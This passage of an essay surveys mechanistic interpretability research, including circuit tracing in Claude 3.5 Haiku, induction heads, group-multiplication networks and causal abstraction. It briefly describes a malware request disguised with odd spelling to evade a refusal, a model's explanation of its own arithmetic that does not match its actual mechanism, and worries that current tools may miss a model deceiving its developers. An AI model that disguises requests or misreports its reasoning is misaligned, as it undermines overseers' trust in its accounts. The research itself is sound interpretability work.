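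The researchers did find induction heads with more interesting abilities in a model with 13 billion weights. One attended to the corresponding word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". Each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and the number depended on the combination. At the colon, about 65 per cent of the head's attention went to earlier lines with the same combination. The researchers suggest that these heads match meanings in the way that simpler ones match words. This is plausible, but the researchers could not trace the heads' workings through the weights as they had in a two-layer model.

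### Two things called in-context learning

Most people use "in-context learning" in a slightly different sense, to mean picking up a task from a few examples such as "hot: cold, tall: short". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that this ability depends mainly on another type of attention head.

Two earlier teams had discovered that some heads produce a "function vector", a compact representation of the task. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled examples of the same task. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

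Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. When they disabled induction heads, the models got worse at learning from examples, as earlier researchers had found. But many induction heads also score fairly highly as function-vector heads, so this result did not show which of the two properties mattered. They therefore disabled induction heads again but spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as little damage as disabling heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage.

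But when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights. The difference shrank as models grew. So the two studies conflict much less than they seem to, because they mostly measured different abilities.

Induction heads also remain important for some patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted the next token no better than chance, while a model with 3 billion weights did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

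Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed later, but the researchers saw no head do the reverse. They speculate that induction is a simple method that helps a model learn a better one. If so, Olsson and colleagues may have correctly explained the jump during training but not the finished model, a possibility they had raised themselves.

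This episode gives some support to the empirical view. Researchers made a specific claim about a mechanism, others tested it with methods both sides accept, and the claim became narrower. But someone also had to notice that one name covered two abilities, so repeating the 2022 experiments on bigger models would not have been enough.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

An attention head is a large component and may do many unrelated jobs. In 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing smaller steps and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings.

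The researchers considered the neurons in Haiku's feed-forward blocks too hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a "replacement model", which imitates the feed-forward blocks using a far larger number of features. Only a few of these features are active at a time. At layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$, and the features at that layer and all earlier ones jointly reconstruct the output of the feed-forward block:

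$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{m \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{m \to \ell}\, a^m.$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The replacement is trained to match the original block's output, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token on average. A researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely.

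To study one prompt, the team adds "error" terms for whatever the features failed to reconstruct and fixes every attention weight at its value in Haiku. The result gives exactly the same output as Haiku and is simple enough to draw as a graph, because the input to each feature is now a sum of earlier features' activities, each multiplied by a connecting weight. The team then deletes the least important parts of the graph and groups similar features by hand.

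For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Late in the model, the paths combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.) When the model is asked how it got the answer, its reply describes the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned how to add.

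The features that combine a 6 and a 9 work like an entry in a memorised addition table. The architecture explains why the model needs them. Before its threshold is applied, a feature's activity is a sum of one amount for each number being added. Write $f(x, y)$ for this total. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four amounts. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be positive for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so it would also be positive for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. The model therefore can't get from the separate numbers to their sum in one step. Here the known design does explain part of the learned procedure, although only after researchers had found the procedure.

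The team tested the graph by changing activity in Haiku. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened but the estimate of the size remained. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, although 92 would have fit the pattern better, as if the model had added 6 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiments are better evidence that there are two paths than for any precise account of how the paths combine.

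The same table entry, for 6 and 9, is active in texts that contain no addition sign. One such text is a list of academic references that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started around 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year the volume came out, 1995, which the model predicts. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model has a procedure for adding, because a system that had only memorised common sums would not be expected to use the same internal step for a journal reference.

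The analysis also meets the requirement that behavioural tests could not. Researchers have found and altered the components responsible for each simpler ability, and these abilities (estimating a size and looking up a digit) are simpler than adding two-digit numbers.

The researchers also traced how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another that links Dallas to Austin more directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

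### What the graphs leave out

These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this fraction is hard to measure precisely because it depends on what satisfies a researcher. They say that even in the successful cases, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One reason is that the replacement model is inaccurate. For Haiku, its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement without corrections in a smaller, 18-layer research model, it chose the same next token as the original only half the time on test prompts that left out the easiest predictions. In a graph, error terms make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them, and they have no inputs in the graph. Their effect is sometimes small. In one case, though, the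 model refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with odd spelling and capitals. Almost everything active on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The lack of an explanation for attention is at least as serious a problem. The graph takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Their graph for Haiku shows that the earlier "Sally" made the model say "Sally", but not that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. That step is central to an induction head, so the method misses in a commercial model what researchers could already explain in a model with two layers.

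The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because a feature marks B as the correct option. The model relies on attention to identify 1945 as the right year and connect it with B, but the graph doesn't explain that attention.

Even an accurate replacement might work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A version of the method that treats each layer separately produced a graph with a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The usual version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other in turn in the longer one. If Haiku really works that way, the shorter graph reproduces its activity but not its computation.

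The researchers check for this by making the same change in the replacement and the original. The effects are quite similar one layer later, but the differences build up over many layers. The graphs therefore predict a feature's immediate effects better than its effects at the end of the model.

An explanation can also be correct but incomplete. When Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path runs from the name to basketball and another runs from the word "sport" to sports in general. Suppose a team found that the first path alone was enough to produce the answer. They would have a working circuit but could not use it to predict what the model would say about an athlete it had never heard of. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths in nearly every prompt they studied, so this risk is common.

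### Models built to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to understand. Barez and colleagues survey several such methods, including training with sparse weights. In a weight-sparse transformer, nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron or attention channel connects to only a few others and researchers have far fewer connections to follow.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in this way in 2025. One model had to close a quotation in a piece of Python code with the right mark, single or double. In the circuit they found, the model first detects a quotation mark and its type. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end, where the model writes the matching mark. This explanation is about as clear as the account of an induction head, and it covers a model with feed-forward blocks, which Elhage and colleagues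 had left out.

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A larger sparse model can recover some of the lost capability, but it needs much more computation than an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has.

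Sparse models are still useful evidence about ordinary ones. They show that a network can learn some tasks by a procedure short enough for a person to follow. People who think trained networks are irreducibly complicated might have doubted this. But sparse models don't show that an ordinary model uses the same procedure. A model with plenty of connections may spread the job over many components simply because nothing in its training discourages this.

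### How much of a model researchers can explain

In 2021 researchers could fully explain the algorithms used by models with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. By 2025 they could trace some of the steps behind the answers of Haiku, Anthropic's commercial chatbot. This is rapid progress, but the later explanations are less complete. Nobody has explained everything that Haiku does for even one of the prompts in Anthropic's papers.

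Part of the problem is the amount of labour involved. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, an experienced researcher usually gets the overall picture from a graph within an hour or two, and that checking it can take longer. At that rate, researchers could cover only a tiny sample of what a chatbot is asked. AI systems may be able to do much of this work. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that propose mechanisms, design and run experiments, and check the results, while people set the goals.

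In one study, the agents looked at how models keep facts apart from other people's beliefs. Suppose a model knows that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey and reads that James thinks it is in Los Angeles. It may wrongly answer Los Angeles when asked where the final is, or New Jersey when asked where James thinks it is. The agents found that switching off one of the 128 attention heads in Pythia-1B cut accuracy on questions about the person's beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34, while the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed. Switching off a few other heads cut accuracy on the factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 1.00.

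Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in patients. If one injury damages one ability and a different injury damages another, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. The result therefore makes the claim that a model separates beliefs from facts somewhat more concrete. It does not yet show how the heads do this, and Pythia-1B is tiny compared with a commercial model. Wang and colleagues say that mechanistic understanding of AI remains hard to obtain and to scale.

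More labour would not solve every problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but each feature covered only some, and the features in larger replacement models were more specific still. A larger replacement captures more of what the model does but gives researchers more pieces to put together, which is Søgaard's trade-off between accuracy and brevity. Lindsey and colleagues encountered this trade-off throughout their work, and say their most consistent finding is the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers.

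Barez and colleagues list incompleteness and scale among the field's open problems. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and they consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the most serious failures, such as a model that deceives its developers. They propose a common framework for evaluating explanations along five dimensions to make claims easier to compare.

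On balance, the evidence supports the empirical view for particular abilities. Researchers have found procedures that nobody designed, used them to predict the effects of new interventions, and corrected one another when they claimed too much. Ordinary sciences progress this way, and such progress would be hard to explain if trained models were only an unreadable mass of numbers. There is much less evidence that such work will eventually explain a whole model. Researchers would need a replacement model that also accounts for attention, and would need to show that its graphs become no more complicated as it becomes more accurate. So far, greater accuracy has come with more specific features, which is what we would expect if size were a large part of the problem.

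## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

More than one explanation of a circuit can pass every test that researchers accept. The best place to look for such rival explanations is a network small enough to examine completely.

### Two explanations of the same small network

Suppose a red, a green and a blue book stand on a shelf in that order. There are six ways to rearrange them, counting the one that leaves them in place, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing one of the six. If we swap the first two books and then the last two, we get green, blue, red. If we swap the last two first, we get blue, red, green, so the order of the steps matters. Mathematicians call a collection of operations like this a group.

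The networks in Wu and colleagues' proofs of accuracy combine rearrangements of five objects in the same way. Each network receives two rearrangements as arbitrary labels, such as number 17 and number 92, and must give the label of their combination. The labels don't indicate any connection to objects or positions.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained networks of this kind with representation theory, which replaces the elements of a group with matrices. Multiplying two of the matrices then corresponds to combining two elements. For three books, imagine one book at each corner of an equilateral triangle. Swapping two books flips the triangle, and moving all three along by one place turns it by a third of a circle. Each flip or turn is a 2 × 2 matrix. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ for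 its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

The trace, written tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is correct, the product of the three matrices is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace.

They had good evidence for this. In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the output scores. One consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the other records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. When the team removed the part of the hidden layer's activity that corresponds to the product of the 4 × 4 matrices, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, much worse than random guessing. Removing activity that played no part in the explanation did not increase the loss.

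In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found that most neurons respond to sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the first book to third place.

A neuron can test for this set without multiplying any matrices. The first rearrangement contributes 2, 0 or −2, depending on whether it moves the first book to place 1, 2 or 3. The second contributes −2, 0 or 2, depending on whether the book it moves to third place comes from place 1, 2 or 3. The sum is zero exactly when the first book ends up third. In the example above, swapping the first two books moves the red book to place 2, and swapping the last two moves it from place 2 to place 3, so the sum is 0 + 0 = 0. In the opposite order, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and the red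 book does not end up third. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect those cases. With enough such pairs, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence supports cosets just as well. The case of three books makes it easy to see why. If the network counts how many books a candidate answer puts in the right place, it ranks the candidates exactly as the trace does:

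| Candidate answer | Books in the right place | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 3 | 2 |
| Three others, each one swap away | 1 | 0 |
| Two others, each a turn of the triangle away | 0 | −1 |

The trace is always one less than the count, and the same is true for the 4 × 4 matrices for five objects. Nobody could therefore tell from the output scores whether the network computes the trace or the count.

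Stander and colleagues therefore examined the networks' internal activity. They trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six, and for over 99 per cent of the neurons they found cosets that accounted for at least some of the variation in activity. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of even and odd, where the matrices are 1 and −1. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4 instead of 0. If neurons test for cosets, this should help, because each neuron no longer needs a partner. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss, already tiny, fell further, which the matrix explanation gave no reason to expect.

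### An explanation that includes both

Wu and colleagues found gaps in both explanations. Chughtai and colleagues never worked out how the hidden layer multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues didn't explain why the network has its particular weights. Many other weights would also make the sum zero in the right cases, and some of those would work badly.

In the triangle, the matrices move the corners in exactly the way the rearrangements move the books. Wu and colleagues discovered that the networks rely on a set of points like these corners. For five objects, the points are usually five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron compares two of the points, $b$ and $b'$, and together the neurons give a candidate answer the score

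$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[a \cdot (b - b')\big]\;\; b \cdot \rho(g)\, b',$$

where $a$ is now a fixed vector that comes from training, and $g$ is what remains of the candidate answer after we undo both inputs. If the candidate is correct, $g$ does nothing.

For the triangle, the correct answer gets the highest score. The product $b \cdot b'$ is 1 if the two corners are the same and −½ if they are different. Pairs of identical corners contribute nothing because their ReLU term is zero. For the correct answer, every remaining product is −½, so with the minus sign in front, each term raises the score or leaves it unchanged. For a wrong answer, $g$ moves some corners onto others, so some products become 1 and lower the score.

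Wu and colleagues proved that a function has this form if it has both the property that Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one that Stander and colleagues noticed. Their explanation also accounts for Chughtai and colleagues' finding that networks use one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The more common set needs only five points, and so 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

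This looks more like normal scientific progress than a choice that no evidence could settle. The two earlier explanations each described part of a structure that neither team had fully seen, and the new one predicts more than either. Later work has also begun to explain how the structure arises. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, under an idealised form of training, each neuron converges to a single basic representation.

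But Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. Many of the others departed from their explanation in specific ways, such as missing pairs of points. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that they knew could not work by cosets, and got results in the same direction. The experiments could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was weak evidence for it. Researchers can be misled about a chatbot if they can be misled about a network with one hidden layer, where they can try every input and already know the mathematics.

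### 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons

Wu and colleagues had only two rival explanations to reconcile. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted every explanation of a certain kind that fits a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the second is 1 and the first is 0.

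The team first listed the parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is deleted, and found 85 of these circuits. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's activity. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also tried the opposite approach, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms and found both, in a total of 159 places.

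As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations for each task, although the improvement levelled off after four tasks. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights. But the team also found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network it trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

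The problem is smaller than these numbers suggest, for two reasons. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from the small random noise that the team added, so there are very few cases in which an explanation could turn out wrong. And many of the 85 circuits may not be rivals at all. If an aeroplane can fly on either of its two engines, an engineer who switches off each in turn will find two "circuits" that are each enough for flight. Both engines normally run together, so these are not competing explanations of what keeps the plane up. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that would help here, which also requires a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out.

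The different readings of a single circuit are harder to dismiss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has one ideal explanation, made up of the computations it actually performs, and that researchers should try to match it. But a network has only one set of activations for a given input, and all 536 or so readings of a circuit are interpretations of that same set. Even a perfect record of the activations doesn't determine what they stand for, which is where the readings differ.

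### When any algorithm fits any network

Many researchers try to solve this problem with causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for interpretability, which needs to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings. Researchers look for a mapping between the network's states and the variables of an algorithm. If we change a variable in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network, both should give the same answer.

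The next word in "Ann and Bob found a mango, and Bob gave it to" should be "Ann". A simple algorithm for this uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. To test whether a language model works this way, researchers run it on a sentence where the giver is named first, such as "Carla and Dan found a mango, and Carla gave it to". They then copy the part of that run's activity that supposedly holds the variable into the run about Ann and Bob. If the explanation is right, the model should now answer "Bob".

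Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if researchers allow any translation at all. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- For every possible answer, each layer has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
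- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gets the task right.

The second and third conditions make the trick possible. Because every input leaves a different trace, a complicated enough translation can in effect identify the input and then pick whatever activity leads to the required answer. Someone with a long enough codebook could similarly read a weather forecast out of a shopping list, but the forecast would come from the codebook.

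Experiments suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm for the mango sentences on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. When they used a small neural network as a flexible translation, they got a perfect match even on untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they cannot do the task.

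Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, in which a variable corresponds to certain directions in the model's activity. Linear translations didn't fit the random models. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and they improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes linear translations look like the right choice, but they could not find an argument to support that intuition. There is also good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear translation would miss. Researchers who allow more complicated translations may find this information, but they also risk finding information that the network doesn't store.

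The flexible translations did fail one test, matching poorly on sentences with names that had not appeared in the sentences used to fit them. A translation that has found where the model keeps track of the giver should also work for new names. Researchers can therefore expose many bad translations by trying them on new cases, but this doesn't tell them in advance how much complexity to allow.

### Neurons or features

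Researchers also have to choose which units to translate. The teams that traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku used learned features because they thought single neurons were too mixed. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an October 2026 essay that this was largely a mistake.

A standard example of a mixed neuron, from InceptionV1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while round shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata believes that many neurons start with one job during training and acquire related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself".

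In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with current AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, his preliminary estimate is about 90 per cent, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, these figures don't measure quite the same thing as the old one, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

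Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with the neurons in its feed-forward blocks as with learned features, and they used those neurons to trace circuits.

Neurons have the advantage of being defined by the model's architecture, whereas features depend on a second round of training. This training can produce different features when it starts from different random numbers, which Barez and colleagues list as a known problem. Someone who finds a circuit made of features therefore has to ask whether another set of features would have given a different circuit.

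Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the matrix explanation of the group networks, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. This is a serious worry, for much the same reason that unrestricted translations are. With a label as vague as "things with edges", almost any neuron has one meaning. "Pointed shapes" is more specific. Both it and the old label fit pictures of cats and cars, but only "pointed shapes" predicts a response to flames. Researchers could check labels for language models in the same way, by writing down each label before using it to predict the neuron's activity on new text.

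Nanda also doubts that understanding most of what a neuron does would give a complete picture of the model. A neuron that detects pointed objects might do something different in combination with others. The best unit of analysis may also vary from one part of a model to another. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will need different tools for the residual stream, the feed-forward blocks and attention.

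### How researchers can choose

Méloux and colleagues note that physics has similar cases. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a moving object in terms of different basic quantities, yet make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever version makes a problem easier, and still consider the motion of a pendulum understood.

If two explanations of a network make the same predictions for every possible input and every possible change to the network's activity, nobody who wants to predict or control the network has any reason to care which is right. If their predictions differ somewhere, an experiment could in principle decide between them. But nobody can try every input to a language model, so two explanations might fit every test for years and then turn out to differ on something important. For example, one might imply that the model refuses to help with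 any cyberattack, and the other that it refuses only when the request looks like those in its training. Finding an input for which their predictions differ is an empirical problem, though it may be a very hard one.

Scientists also choose between explanations by their virtues, such as simplicity, success with new predictions and the ability to account for several findings at once. Simplicity helped least in these studies. Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. Testing new predictions helped more. The tests revealed which translations worked only for familiar names, and they supported pointed shapes over cats and cars as an explanation. Wu and colleagues' explanation of the group networks has the third virtue, since it accounts for both earlier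 sets of findings and for the networks' tendency to use some matrices rather than others.

None of these virtues determines how complicated a translation may be before it stops describing the model's computation and starts performing that computation itself. Sutter and colleagues say that researchers have to decide this case by case. They also point out that researchers never resolved an earlier debate about how complex a probe should be (a probe is a small classifier used to detect information inside a model). This part of the problem is philosophical because two teams could agree on every score and still disagree about which translations should count.

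Some of the disagreement disappears once we ask what each explanation is for. The traces of matrices can be used to predict a group network's output scores, cosets are better for predicting when a particular neuron will be active, and proving that the network is accurate requires the points that Wu and colleagues found. All three descriptions can be true of the same network. But differences in purpose can't resolve the disagreement over whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues claimed that it does, while Stander and colleagues looked for this and didn't find it.

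## Whether the brain is opaque in the same way

The empirical view of transformers relies on a comparison with the brain. Nobody can yet say how a brain understands a sentence, but most scientists expect to find out through more experiments. If a transformer is opaque in the same way, they should expect experiments to explain it too. They might even be able to use each to help explain the other.

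### Examining a model and examining a doctor

Researchers have much better access to a model than to a brain.

| | Trained transformer | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Access to every value | They can record every number in a forward pass | A scanner measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each with hundreds of thousands of neurons |
| Exact repetition | The same text and random choices give the same calculation | People remember the first attempt, and their brains keep changing |
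| Free intervention | They can overwrite any number and then restore it | Drugs and surgery affect many cells at once, and ethics rules out most experiments |
| Copying | They can make any number of identical copies | Nobody can copy a brain |
| Known origin | Developers can store the starting weights, the training texts and their order | Nobody records a whole life |

Søgaard, who attributes inference-opacity to size, ends his argument by asking what we are comparing networks with. He imagines a doctor called Mary. By chance, every patient she has seen with sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, had bushy eyebrows. Eric, who has bushy eyebrows too, complains of shallow breathing at night, and Mary diagnoses sleep apnoea. He noticed that she kept looking at his eyebrows, and he suspects they influenced her diagnosis. Mary can't tell whether they did, because people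 often don't know what led them to a decision. She may not even remember the earlier patients' faces.

Suppose a language model had made the diagnosis. Its account of its own reasons might be false, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds. But an investigator could delete only the mention of eyebrows from Eric's notes and run the model again. If the diagnosis changed, the eyebrows had influenced it. This wouldn't work with Mary, because she would remember Eric. Psychologists could show the two versions of the notes to two groups of doctors, but they would learn only what doctors do on average.

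Søgaard concludes that, in practice, networks are less opaque than people. The calculations inside both are too complicated to grasp, but those inside a person also mostly cannot be observed. A perfect brain scanner would remove only the second obstacle, because an explanation in terms of billions of neurons would not be useful. Some devices let people spell words with over 90 per cent accuracy by measuring electrical activity in the brain. They reveal which letter someone has chosen, but not how the person chose it.

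He draws the same contrast for training-opacity. Developers who keep a complete training record can find out what happened at any step. To do the same for Mary, we would need a recording of her brain and surroundings since birth.

Søgaard is right about access, but we can predict a lot about people without looking inside their brains. We can assume that Mary wants her patients to recover and that she can count 29 objects about as well as 30. Thousands of assumptions like these hold for nearly everyone. They are less reliable for language models, as GPT-4's trouble with lists of 29 letters showed, so a model can be harder to predict than a person even though it is easier to examine.

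### Animals with a known wiring diagram

In 1986, John White and colleagues published a complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Forty years later, nobody can work out the worm's behaviour from the diagram alone, which suggests that poor access is not the main reason brains are hard to explain.

The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one neuron affects another or whether it excites or inhibits the other. Neurons also release chemicals that reach cells with no direct connection to them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time while recording the others, and measured the effects for more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often spread differently from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because of these chemicals.

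A transformer's weights include the strength and sign of every connection. The worm's wiring diagram is therefore more like an architecture without its weights than a trained model. Its failure to explain behaviour is weak evidence about what researchers can learn from a complete set of weights.

Biologists have done better with the fruit fly by filling in some of what the diagram leaves out. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues combined it with predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them to build a simulation in which every neuron followed the same simple rule. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding.

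Janne Lappalainen and colleagues knew how 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system connect, but they lacked several facts about how those cells behave. They built a neural network with the same connections and trained it to detect motion in order to estimate the missing values. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Both teams already knew roughly what their circuits were for. Someone who knows that a circuit detects motion knows which inputs to try and what to look for in the response. The researchers who found induction heads had a similar advantage, because they knew that the model could continue a repeated pattern. It is much harder to work out what the parts are for from a complete diagram alone.

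### A microprocessor as a test animal

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether perfect data would be enough to understand a system by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip that engineers understand completely. The idea goes back to a 2002 essay in which Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the comparison, in which an engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would get a hundred radios, remove one transistor from each and listen for odd noises.

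The chip was the MOS 6502, a processor from the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Their simulation is accurate enough to run old games. Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of one animal, and recorded every transistor while each game started up. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

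They could judge the results because engineering students learn what a good explanation of a chip looks like. To add two numbers, for example, the chip reads the instruction from memory, fetches the numbers from small stores called registers, sends them through an adder and saves the result. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording began by removing one transistor at a time, much as a neuroscientist studies brain injuries. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so a careless researcher might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". But these transistors do simple jobs, such as forming part of an adder, and none is specialised for a game.

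The other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few transistors whose activity depended strongly on brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting the brightness |
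| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some correct links between regions | Other links were wrong or missing |
| Summarise all the activity with six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals matter, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

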